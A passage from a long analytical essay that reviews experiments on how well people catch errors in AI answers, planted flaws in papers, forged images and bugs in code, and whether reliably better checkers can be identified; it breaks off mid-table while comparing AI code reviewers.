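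Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs confirmation. The chance of a bonus for good questioning strategies made no measurable difference.

Every participant faced one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer. Another 12 people had clicked the wrong button, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. The other 40, or 21% of all participants, drew out contradictions or pieced together information from several questions. These are the clearest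 cases of skilled checking in the study, but because each person faced only one wrong answer, the study can't show whether those 40 would succeed again.

The researchers also tested whether a good questioner's strategy could be copied. They gave GPT-3.5 an example conversation from each participant, told it to imitate that person's approach, and tested it on 72 new questions. It normally scored 75%, but 84.9% when imitating the best participant. That was the best of 192 results, so it will look impressive partly by luck. Recchia and colleagues also doubt that this participant had an especially clever way of evaluating claims. The conversations were long, and they probably just gave the model more steps in which to reconsider.

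In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could consult an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they did not. If so, a screening test of this kind would select people with broad knowledge, who might be no better than others at recognising a bad argument.

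### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had completed a short version of the task reliably, and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants stated their initial view and read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. They then searched online for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools. Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

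The guidance did not help, possibly because subject experts thought only about 40% of its suggested questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. More surprisingly, after about 16 hours of research each, participants' answers were no better than if they had copied GPT-4's. On average, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after searching, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of the AI's claims may have made people trust its conclusion. Paying later participants $15 per correct answer did not remove the effect.

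The participants' scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in the group without guidance and 6 in the group with it. On a 48-question test with 74% accuracy, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points if all the questions were equally hard. So the scores are no evidence that some participants were more accurate than others.

The probability people assigned to the correct answer is a finer measure and revealed modest differences between them, but it also reflects how bold their estimates were. The variance between questions was almost nine times the variance between people. The individual data are also flawed because the researchers allowed substitutes, and at least one freelancer passed the work to somebody else.

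Seeing the AI's answer may have hidden differences in ability. If everyone had copied GPT-4, they would all have scored 75%, whatever their skill. Ten other people answered the same questions using only web search. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58.3%.

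We can roughly estimate how much of that spread was luck. The observed variance was 0.12², or 0.0144, and luck would account for about 0.73 × 0.27/48, or 0.0041. The remaining 0.0103 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 points in true accuracy and a reliability of about 0.7. After allowing for regression to the mean, we would expect the two best people to score about 85% and 83% on a new set of similar questions, well above the average of 73%.

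This is some of the best evidence so far that people differ in a useful way, but it comes from only ten people, whom Recchia and colleagues recruited separately from the randomised groups. The scores may reflect effort as much as skill, since someone who scores 50% on two-choice questions may not have searched seriously. The ten participants were also finding answers themselves, and someone good at that may still be swayed by a persuasive wrong answer.

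It is unclear what the two best searchers did differently. Training GPT-4o on 72 records of their searches made it no more accurate than simply asking it the questions. One inexpensive idea is to have raters do their research before they see the AI's answer. The comparison between the groups suggests this would at least make good searchers easier to identify, though nobody in the study did both.

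### Planted errors in an AI judge's scores

Dong and colleagues, whose experts missed the error about meiosis, tested each person on more known errors. The 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI judge's scores and said how much they agreed with each. These included 26 planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's real score on a five-point scale. The researchers had dropped planted errors that an expert could not recognise from the video alone, so the task mostly tested attention and judgment and required little outside knowledge.

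Their catch rate of 44% and false-alarm rate of 10% give a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so they could tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones to some extent but were reluctant to object. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Their catch rate rose from 29% when the planted score was two points off to 55% when it was four points off.

Dong and colleagues also report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.77. This is the chance that a randomly chosen planted score received less agreement than a randomly chosen correct one, and guessing would give 0.5. The figure pools ratings from all 12 experts, so it doesn't show who did best. If some experts agree readily with everything and others object readily, pooling can also understate how well each one tells planted scores from correct ones.

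The study gives no catch rate or AUC for individual experts. It does report that each expert's blind scores, made before seeing the AI's, differed from the group's consensus by an average of 0.58 to 1.00 points. With 120 scores per person, chance probably does not explain that whole range. But an expert can be far from the consensus because of unusual standards, and one close to it may still miss a planted error. After seeing the AI's real scores, 8 of the 12 experts moved closer to the reference scores.

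Dong and colleagues have released the anonymized ratings from all 12 experts, who rated the same 26 planted scores and 80 correct ones. Anyone could calculate each expert's catch rate on half of the planted errors and test whether it predicts the rate on the other half. They could also check whether the experts with the most accurate blind scores caught more errors. With only 12 experts, the results would be rough, but they could reveal lasting differences between raters, which the pooled AUC cannot measure.

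### Students who could solve the problem themselves

People do much better when the material is within their ability. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave 38 engineering students four short solutions by GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice problems in introductory physics. Two of the solutions were wrong. The students caught 92% of the wrong solutions and flagged 21% of the correct ones as wrong, which gives a d' of about 2.2, twice that of the experts who checked the AI judge.

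The difference probably arises because these students had studied the subject, so they could work out the answer and compare it with the AI's. The participants in the debate experiments could not read the story, and few of the freelancers knew any Lojban. This experiment does not test Irving and Askell's hope that people can judge arguments they could never have produced.

Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often were less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.36), which they describe as poorer detection of hallucinations. But they measured accuracy over all four solutions, and 16 of the students' 22 mistakes were rejections of correct ones. Frequent users may therefore have been too suspicious of correct solutions rather than too trusting of wrong ones. The correlation could also depend heavily on a single question, which accounted for twelve of the mistakes. Each student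 judged only two wrong solutions, which is enough for a useful average across students but too few to identify which students are good checkers.

### Experts who disagree about proofs

Mathematical proofs are an imperfect test because qualified people often disagree about them, even though a proof either works or does not. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, several people independently graded AI-written solutions to 43 questions, which produced 144 pairs of judgments. The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained faulty logic. They gave the same grade on a four-level scale of overall progress in 56.2% of cases.

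The authors take this as a sign that diagnosing an error is partly subjective, and they expect the usual graders, who know their own questions better, to be more reliable. Missed errors could also explain the disagreement, and agreement rates alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Two graders who each independently notice 80% of real errors would disagree about 32% of the flawed proofs, even if every error were completely clear once pointed out.

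A detailed marking scheme does not remove disagreement between markers. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two people used the same scheme to mark 171 student answers. They gave the same score about 45% of the time and often differed by several levels. The mathematics was at a much lower level, so ignorance of advanced mathematics can hardly be the main cause.

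Other projects deal with disagreement by using more experts. In *RMA* (2026), at least three mathematicians independently assessed the AI solutions to each research problem, and they could decline problems outside their field. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. Two of them graded each problem where possible, and a third settled any disagreement. These procedures should produce better verdicts on the proofs, but the final verdicts do not show which graders are good at finding errors.

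Some graders now have AI help, which makes their own skill harder to measure. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) started giving judges an AI-written summary of issues in each proof after they had graded several hundred. The judges said this made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the study compared how often the judges agreed with the AI before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is evidence against bias, but it doesn't establish that the judges caught more errors. Anyone using their grades to select people would also need to know whether a judge had found a mistake independently or read about it in the summary.

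Projects like these could show more about individual graders, with little extra work, by keeping each grader's original verdict and recording how often the third expert upheld it. Over many proofs, these records would begin to separate graders who find real errors from those who object too readily. The third expert can also be wrong, so the project would still need some proofs with already confirmed errors.

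## Experiments with false facts, invented sources and errors in papers

A false fact or an invented source, unlike a flaw in a proof, may not be detectable from the text alone, so readers need to already know it is wrong or check it against other sources.

### Readers of AI text

*Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (Flores Cruz, 2026), doctoral research at the University of Central Florida, tested whether people notice inconsistencies in AI-written explanatory passages. An inconsistency can be internal, between two parts of the text, or external, between the text and what the reader already knows. The first experiment varied whether readers believed a human or an AI had written the passage, which made no significant difference to their catch rate, d' or response bias. Reading comprehension and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) predicted who found the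 errors, but these analyses were exploratory, so the result needs confirmation.

The second experiment showed passages at 100, 300 or 600 words per minute. People caught more inconsistencies at the slowest speed than at the fastest, but they were also more willing to flag passages, and speed had no effect on d'. Flores Cruz concludes that slower presentation improved detection, but a more cautious reading is that it made people flag passages more often, including sound ones.

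In a study led by Mark Steyvers and summarised by UC Irvine (2025), 301 people each estimated how likely an AI model's answers to 40 exam-style questions were to be correct. On average they overestimated the model's accuracy, and they trusted longer explanations more even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate. They judged the answers more accurately when the researchers made the model's wording match its internal confidence, for example with "I am not sure". Changing the wording in this way can help without selecting better readers. With 40 questions per person, the data might also show whether some participants were consistently better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

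Students should be good subjects for such tests, because they have studied the material and their grade gives them a reason to try. *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, by Dang and Nguyen, describes a coursework question that asked 211 econometrics students to identify false information in ChatGPT's answers. The paper says in one place that 20% of the students failed to detect it and in another that only 20% succeeded, so we can't use the result to judge how well students do.

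### Errors that a lookup can settle

A reader can search for an invented article's title and find within a minute or two that it probably doesn't exist. It takes longer to catch a real article cited for a claim it doesn't contain, because the reader has to open the article and find the relevant passage. Other errors, like the one about meiosis, are hard to even suspect without knowing the field.

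An experiment shows that AI reviewers can make up for missing knowledge by looking things up. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The citation errors ranged from a slightly misquoted number to a reversed conclusion. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% of the citation errors. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. In the machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to know the literature already, that system caught 53% of the citation errors, while three others caught between 58% and 60%.

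None of these experiments tested the same people on both kinds of error, so any answer about which kind separates people more is tentative. How much people differ at catching errors that require knowledge depends on who is in the group. All 12 raters missed the error about meiosis, while Deutsch and Oca's engineering students caught 92% of the wrong physics solutions. Within each group, people had similar knowledge and little room to differ. A mixed group of applicants would probably differ a great deal, because someone who doesn't know the subject can miss every such error however hard they try.

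Lookup errors probably separate people less in a mixed group, but they may matter more among people with the same training. People differ in whether they think to search, whether they bother and how well they search, and these differences can be large. The ten people who answered Recchia and colleagues' questions using only web search scored between 50% and 90%. An employer can reduce such differences by making the search compulsory, as the designers of the retrieval system did, but can't use a rule to give people knowledge of a field such as astrophysics.

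### Peer reviewers and planted errors

Scientific journals ran some of the largest tests of error-catching long before anyone used AI to write papers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 peer reviewers, researchers who comment on manuscripts before a journal decides whether to publish them. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names and asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference, with group averages between 1.7 and 2.1.

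One of the researchers later described the results in *Peer review* (Martyn, 2011), an imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. The editor says that a few reviewers found four or five errors, more found one or two, and "quite a lot" found none. Nobody found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

Luck could produce most of these differences. If all 221 reviewers had the same 25% chance of catching each error, we would expect about 22 to find none, 24 to find four or five, and one to find more than five. Unless "quite a lot" means far more than 22, the trial provides little evidence that some reviewers were better than others.

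The scores also depend on what reviewers chose to write down. Times Higher Education printed a letter from a reviewer who had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. The reviewer may have noticed other errors, or might have found them with another hour's work. People designing a test for raters can avoid this problem by asking them to list every error, which journals don't normally do.

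Godlee and colleagues tested each reviewer on a single paper. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent the same three test papers to 607 *BMJ* reviewers during a trial of reviewer training, so they measured many reviewers more than once. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the papers contained nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. The average number of major errors found ranged from 2.58 (standard deviation 1.9) to about 3.

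That spread is wider than luck would produce. If everyone had the same 29% chance of catching each major error, the variance would be 9 × 0.287 × 0.713, or 1.84. The observed variance was 1.9², or 3.61. A standard formula for estimating reliability from one sitting, Kuder–Richardson 21, gives

reliability = (9/8) × (1 − 1.84/3.61) ≈ 0.55

This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points in reviewers' true catch rates, well above the 10 points assumed in the earlier examples. If those rates are roughly normally distributed, reviewers who scored in the top tenth on this paper would catch about half of the errors in a similar paper, compared with 29% for the average reviewer.

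But some of those 16 points must come from how much time people had that week and how fully they wrote up their objections. Comparing the same people's scores on all three papers would separate these temporary differences from lasting ones, most clearly for the reviewers who received no training. A count of planted errors found would still not measure false alarms.

Editors' ratings are stronger evidence that differences between reviewers last. Callaham and colleagues (1998) followed 395 reviewers at one journal for three and a half years, while editors rated each of their 4,161 reviews from 1 to 5. Ratings of the same reviewer's work tended to be similar, with an intraclass correlation of 0.44. Callaham and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer accounted for 20% of the variation, although an intraclass correlation of 0.44 would normally mean 44%. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an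 average over ten reviews would have a reliability of 0.71 if the figure is 20% and 0.89 if it is 44%. The reviewers averaged between ten and eleven reviews each, so the journal could distinguish them fairly well either way. Some of the consistency may come from editors expecting good work from reviewers they already thought well of.

The journal also had 124 of these reviewers assess a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Their average rating correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. Since both measures contain error, the underlying relationship is probably stronger. The study is unusually useful for selection because repeated ratings of the same people's ordinary work correlated with their performance on planted errors, although each person took the planted-error test only once.

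Reviewers' rate of agreement with the editor's final decision was a much poorer guide, correlating at only 0.26 with the quality ratings and also poorly with finding flaws. This is another reason not to choose raters simply because they agree with others. Qualifications were little help either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted who wrote better reviews.

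### AI reviewers and the differences between human ones

Researchers now give AI systems similar tests. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first version was too easy for the models, so Litvak made it harder by deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

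The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 in its best run and Reviewer3 made 125. Litvak did not check how many of these were false alarms, so the gap in errors caught may partly reflect how readily each system flags problems. Zubeldia and colleagues had each system review clean copies of the papers as well, and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. Trials with human reviewers could use the same design.

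Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's preregistration details (preregistration is a plan that researchers file before collecting data) and its statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the ones that worked. A reviewer has to know what should be there to notice the gap. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about the missing information, but did not test any people.

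If some people can reliably spot such omissions, the omissions would make excellent test items for an employer that already uses AI to check its material. Someone who catches only what the AI catches adds little, even with a high overall score. The items would need regular replacement because Litvak ran these models between March and June 2026, and newer models may find what they missed.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms. They also named the best and worst of each paper's human reviewers, of whom there were usually about three. The study measured whether criticisms were sound and useful. It could not show how many problems a reviewer had missed, because nobody had planted errors in the papers.

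| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |

The gap between the best and worst human reviewers is weak evidence of a difference in skill. The scientists who judged the criticisms also chose the best and worst reviewers, so the two judgments were bound to agree to some extent. Chance alone could also produce a gap this large. Suppose three reviewers each made nine criticisms and had the same 86% chance of being right each time. If the scientists chose the best and worst by score alone, those two would still differ by nearly 20 points on average, more than the 13 points that Kim and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues did not follow reviewers from one paper to another, so their results don't show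 whether the best reviewer of one paper would be the best again.

Human reviewers rarely made the same criticism. About 3% of the pairs of criticisms from two different people matched, compared with 21% for two AI systems. A second human reviewer raised about a quarter of the points the first had made. Reviewers may differ because their expertise leads them to notice different things, or because each chooses a few points from the many they could have made. If expertise is the reason, a company that hired only the top scorers on one kind of error could end up with people who all miss the same other kinds of error.

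### Duplicated and forged images

Elisabeth Bik's search for duplicated images in biomedical papers looks like a case of exceptional skill. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) describes her search by eye through 20,621 papers from 40 journals. In 782 papers (3.8%), images that supposedly showed different experiments were identical or overlapped. Most of the problems involved images such as western blots, in which proteins appear as dark bands. In 230 of the 782 papers, the same image appeared twice unchanged. In 356, one copy was shifted, rotated or reversed, and in 196 someone had altered the image, for instance by copying individual bands.

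Most of these findings were probably real. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which already inspected images for manipulation before publication, had the lowest rate of any journal at 0.3%, while the highest was 12.4%. When the researchers searched 2,425 other papers by authors from the first set of problem papers, 11.1% also contained duplications, about three times the original rate. False alarms would be unlikely to vary this much with a journal's policy or a paper's authorship, although the researchers may have looked harder at authors they already suspected.

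But Bik's catch rate can't be calculated from the search, because nobody knows how many duplications went unnoticed. The search also doesn't show that the skill is rare, since nobody else searched the same papers. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports that other searches have flagged up to 40% of papers, but they covered different research areas, so the rates don't show who was better at searching. Bik and colleagues say that simple inspection can readily identify these images. If they are right, the patience to look through 20,000 papers may be rarer than the skill of spotting duplications. We also don't hear about equally patient people who found little and gave up.

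A second, independent search of the same papers would help to estimate Bik's catch rate. If it turned up 100 genuine duplications and Bik had flagged 70 of them, her rate would be about 70%, provided that the second search did not favour the easier cases. Software could do some of the searching. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes the American Society for Microbiology's adoption of Imagetwin, a program that looks for duplicated images. To find out whether Bik is exceptional, researchers would also have to give other people the same images, with planted duplications and clean controls, and then test everyone again on a new set.

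The closest controlled experiment used forged images instead of duplicated ones. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model alter 52 genuine images of western blots and tumours so that they appeared to show a different result. They asked 24 experienced researchers to tell the forgeries from the originals. The researchers caught 38.5% of the forgeries and wrongly rejected 38.5% of the genuine images, which gives a d' of zero.

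Even so, some of them seemed far better than others at catching forgeries. Their catch rates had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, while luck alone would produce about 7 if everyone judged all 52 forgeries. But overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 7 points, and luck alone would produce about 5. If everyone judged equal numbers of forged and genuine images, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 between catch rate and false-alarm rate, so most of the apparent difference in skill was a difference in how readily people called an image forged.

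Expertise helps people detect some fakes. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, people tried to distinguish real microscope images of tissue from AI-generated ones. Those who had never seen such images were right about 55% of the time, and experts about 70%. Both groups answered faster when they were right, and this effect was stronger among experts. Response times might therefore help a tester distinguish recognition from a lucky guess.

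## Experiments with hidden bugs in code

Computer code is especially well suited to testing who catches errors, because experimenters can verify the errors without relying on expert opinion, as they must with research-level proofs. They can plant a bug on a known line, run the program to confirm that it gives a wrong result, then repair the line and confirm that the result is correct. People can still disagree about what a program should do, however, and running it won't settle that.

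### A price below zero

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked developers to review a change to software that manages employees' vacations. In simplified form, and in Python instead of Java, one of its functions looked like this:

```python
def cost_of_extra_days(days, level):
    """Return the price of the vacation days an employee buys."""
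    return days * price_multiplier(level) * 10
```

The function gives the right price for any ordinary purchase. If the multiplier for an employee's level is 3, five days cost 150. But an employee can also ask to buy −5 days, which makes the price −150, so the company pays the employee. The function needs a lower limit on the number of days.

A reviewer can't find this bug by rereading the arithmetic, because the arithmetic is correct. They have to notice that a user supplies the number of days and that no other code checks it, then try a negative value. They must also recognise that a user could take money by making the price negative.

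Of the 66 developers who reviewed this version, 14 (21%) reported the flaw. Another 80 reviewed a version with an SQL injection vulnerability instead, and 52 (65%) found it. Both flaws come from failing to check what users enter, but SQL injection is a textbook attack, whereas reviewers had to imagine for themselves how someone could exploit the missing limit. Many of the developers who caught the SQL injection vulnerability said it was common and easy to notice.

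Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 developers found. This gives a small test of transfer. After adjusting for security knowledge and habits, Braz and colleagues found that developers who caught the ordinary bug had about 1.4 times the odds of catching the security flaw. The margin of error runs from about half the odds to four times, so this is weak evidence either way. Developers did better if they reviewed code more often or said they thought about vulnerabilities while programming. Years of professional experience made no significant difference.

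### Telling reviewers what to look for

After the first review, Braz and colleagues warned the developers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection now found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the absent limit. The other 60 developers, 41% of the whole group, never found their vulnerability. Everyone who got the warning also got more time, but the extra time alone probably added little, since nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look.

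Another experiment by Braz's group, *Less is More* (2022), randomly assigned 150 participants to different instructions. Everyone reviewed the same code, which had two security flaws: it wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
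| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist of relevant points | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

A one-sentence instruction had a very large effect, and the checklists had no clear additional effect. Most of these developers could evidently recognise at least one of the flaws but were looking for something else. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers on what they focus on during code review, only 9 mentioned security. Once the survey mentioned it, 111 said they always considered it. So a screening test shouldn't mention security if the employer wants to know what candidates notice unprompted.

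The experiment also contains evidence that some people were better than others at finding flaws. Among the 117 participants who were told to look for security problems, 54 found the first flaw and 73 found the second. If finding one were unrelated to finding the other, about 34 people would have found both. At least 42 did, which implies a correlation of about 0.3. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a test with ten such flaws would have a reliability of about 0.8.

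That estimate is probably too high. Both flaws were in the same code, reviewed on the same day, so someone who took the task seriously was more likely to find each one, and reviewers who spent longer did find the first flaw more often. The researchers checked for variation between reviewers and found little or none. However, they modelled each flaw separately, which left one result per person in each model, and that isn't enough to tell whether the same people succeed repeatedly.

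### When each developer faces many bugs

Braz and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Edmundson and colleagues, who hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, but even a reviewer with a 75% chance of catching each one would do so only about 13% of the time. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

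In the same experiment, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The developers' results therefore probably differed partly because some flagged problems more readily than others, as with the researchers who judged forged images.

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) has the richest data on individuals. In the experiment, 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large code changes with 22 bugs in total. The large changes had 9 and 10 bugs, and the average developer found about 35% of them. Scores on these changes varied about twice as much as luck alone would produce. The Kuder–Richardson formula used earlier for the *BMJ* reviewers gives a reliability of about 0.6 for each large change and a standard deviation of 17 or 18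 percentage points in developers' true catch rates.

Review time was the strongest predictor of the number of bugs found and explained about 28% of the variation. An employer could get some of that benefit by giving everyone more time, although people who choose to review for longer may also be the ones who know what to look for.

Baum and colleagues expected working memory to matter most for *delocalised* bugs, which a reviewer can find only by combining information from different parts of the code. In one example, a line passed a column's old and new positions to a function in the wrong order. Neither the line nor the function looked wrong by itself. Forty-five of the developers took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the number of delocalised bugs they found and almost exactly zero with the number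 of other bugs. High scorers could still do badly, and Baum and colleagues conclude that people with average cognitive abilities can be valuable reviewers.

The number of other bugs that reviewers found was a better predictor of who found the delocalised bugs, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Adjusting for review time lowers the correlation only to about 0.38. Skill, or at least diligence, therefore carried over from one kind of bug to another within the same session. This suggests that a sample of the actual work is a better test for employers to use than a measure of general mental ability, even for bugs that seem to demand that ability.

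The length of the code also mattered. In the small change, 38 of the 50 developers noticed the swapped positions. One of the large changes contained two similar swaps, and only 19 developers found one and 16 the other. The developers also seem to have tired, since they spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second. A test of short snippets will therefore overstate how many bugs people catch in long files, and it may miss differences in stamina.

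### Experience and expertise

In Baum and colleagues' data, experience only weakly predicted how many bugs people found. Years of professional development had a rank correlation of 0.24 with that number, and years of using Java, the language of the test, had a correlation of 0.04. How often people currently reviewed code was a slightly better predictor for delocalised bugs, with a correlation of 0.31. Braz and colleagues also found that frequent reviewers did better, though people who are good at reviewing may be asked to do more of it.

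Older research on formal code inspections seems to suggest the opposite. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts that Porter and colleagues found reviewers' expertise to be the best predictor of how many defects a review caught, while changes to the inspection process had a negligible effect. But expertise isn't the same as years in the job, because someone can program for fifteen years without learning the library or type of attack that a particular bug involves.

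How reviewers read code may explain some of the difference between them. In eye-tracking experiments by Uwano and colleagues, and a replication by Sharif and colleagues, reviewers who spent longer reading through the whole program before studying its details found defects faster. *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, which summarises both, explains that reviewers who spent too little time on the first reading lost time on irrelevant lines. A trainer could teach this habit, but the experiments don't establish that people who are taught it get the same benefit.

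### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Studies of people reviewing AI-written code rarely score each person on enough known bugs to compare individuals. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, but each person in their study faced only a few bugs.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was complex, yet their eye movements showed no sign of closer reading. The researchers planted faults in every file but did not score detection, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The study therefore shows that a label changes where people spend their time, but not whether it helps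 them catch more faults.

An author's seniority has a clearer effect on how reviewers judge code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), reviewers rated identical code as less readable and less secure when they believed a junior developer had written it. Disclosing that AI had helped did not have this effect. Senior and junior reviewers did not differ significantly in this bias, and neither group wrote more comments on the junior authors' code. An employer therefore can't assume that senior reviewers are less influenced by who wrote the code. This study also did not count the bugs reviewers found.

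Experts also disagree about whether AI-written software works. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts spent about 58 hours judging whether programs by AI agents met a list of requirements. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of their judgments. All three then argued for another 28.5 hours until they reached a consensus. The consensus is an imperfect answer key, because an expert who argues well may have persuaded the others to accept a mistaken judgment.

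It is also uncertain how well the older results apply to AI-generated code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that the most frequently reported bugs are functional bugs (the program does the wrong thing) and stability problems. Braz's and Edmundson's groups mainly tested security flaws, for which specialised knowledge may matter more.

### CriticGPT and the experienced contractors

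In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI compared its own paid reviewers with AI. It trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because the human reviewers came from the same pool that produced training data for ChatGPT.

To make the test items, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written. They described the bug as if they had caught it in a review, then checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this check, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Other contractors then reviewed the code, and they could run it and consult manuals. Their median self-reported experience with Python was five years, and their median time per item was about 50 minutes.

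Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors who planted them had tried to get them past an AI critic. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The contractors made fewer comments partly because they were less ready to flag possible bugs. The models also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial complaints, and critics that reported more nonexistent bugs tended to catch more real ones too.

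Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to judge what the model had found.

CriticGPT also found errors that ordinary checking had missed. It checked ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When people reviewed the answers it criticised, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that the first rater had called flawless. The gap somewhat overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the first group saw only answers that it had criticised.

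McAleese and colleagues concede that it is "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models". They compared the models with a representative sample of contractors and reported no individual catch rates, so we can't tell from the study how rare such people were or whether anyone could have identified them in advance.

### Do AI reviewers make selection pointless?

If AI was already beating experienced contractors in 2024, carefully selecting human reviewers may seem a waste of money. AI reviewers are cheap. In Shen, Zhang and Wang's *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a review by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about nine cents, and one by the smaller Haiku 5.5 cost less than half a cent. AI reviewers are also very good at catching familiar bugs. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five planted textbook errors in every run, including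 a loop that stopped at the wrong point and a leap-year mistake.

Less familiar bugs are harder to catch. Shen and colleagues tested three Claude models on 90 proposed changes to Django, a framework for building websites. AI agents had written all the changes, and all had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could run the code and write their own tests. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before answering.

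| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
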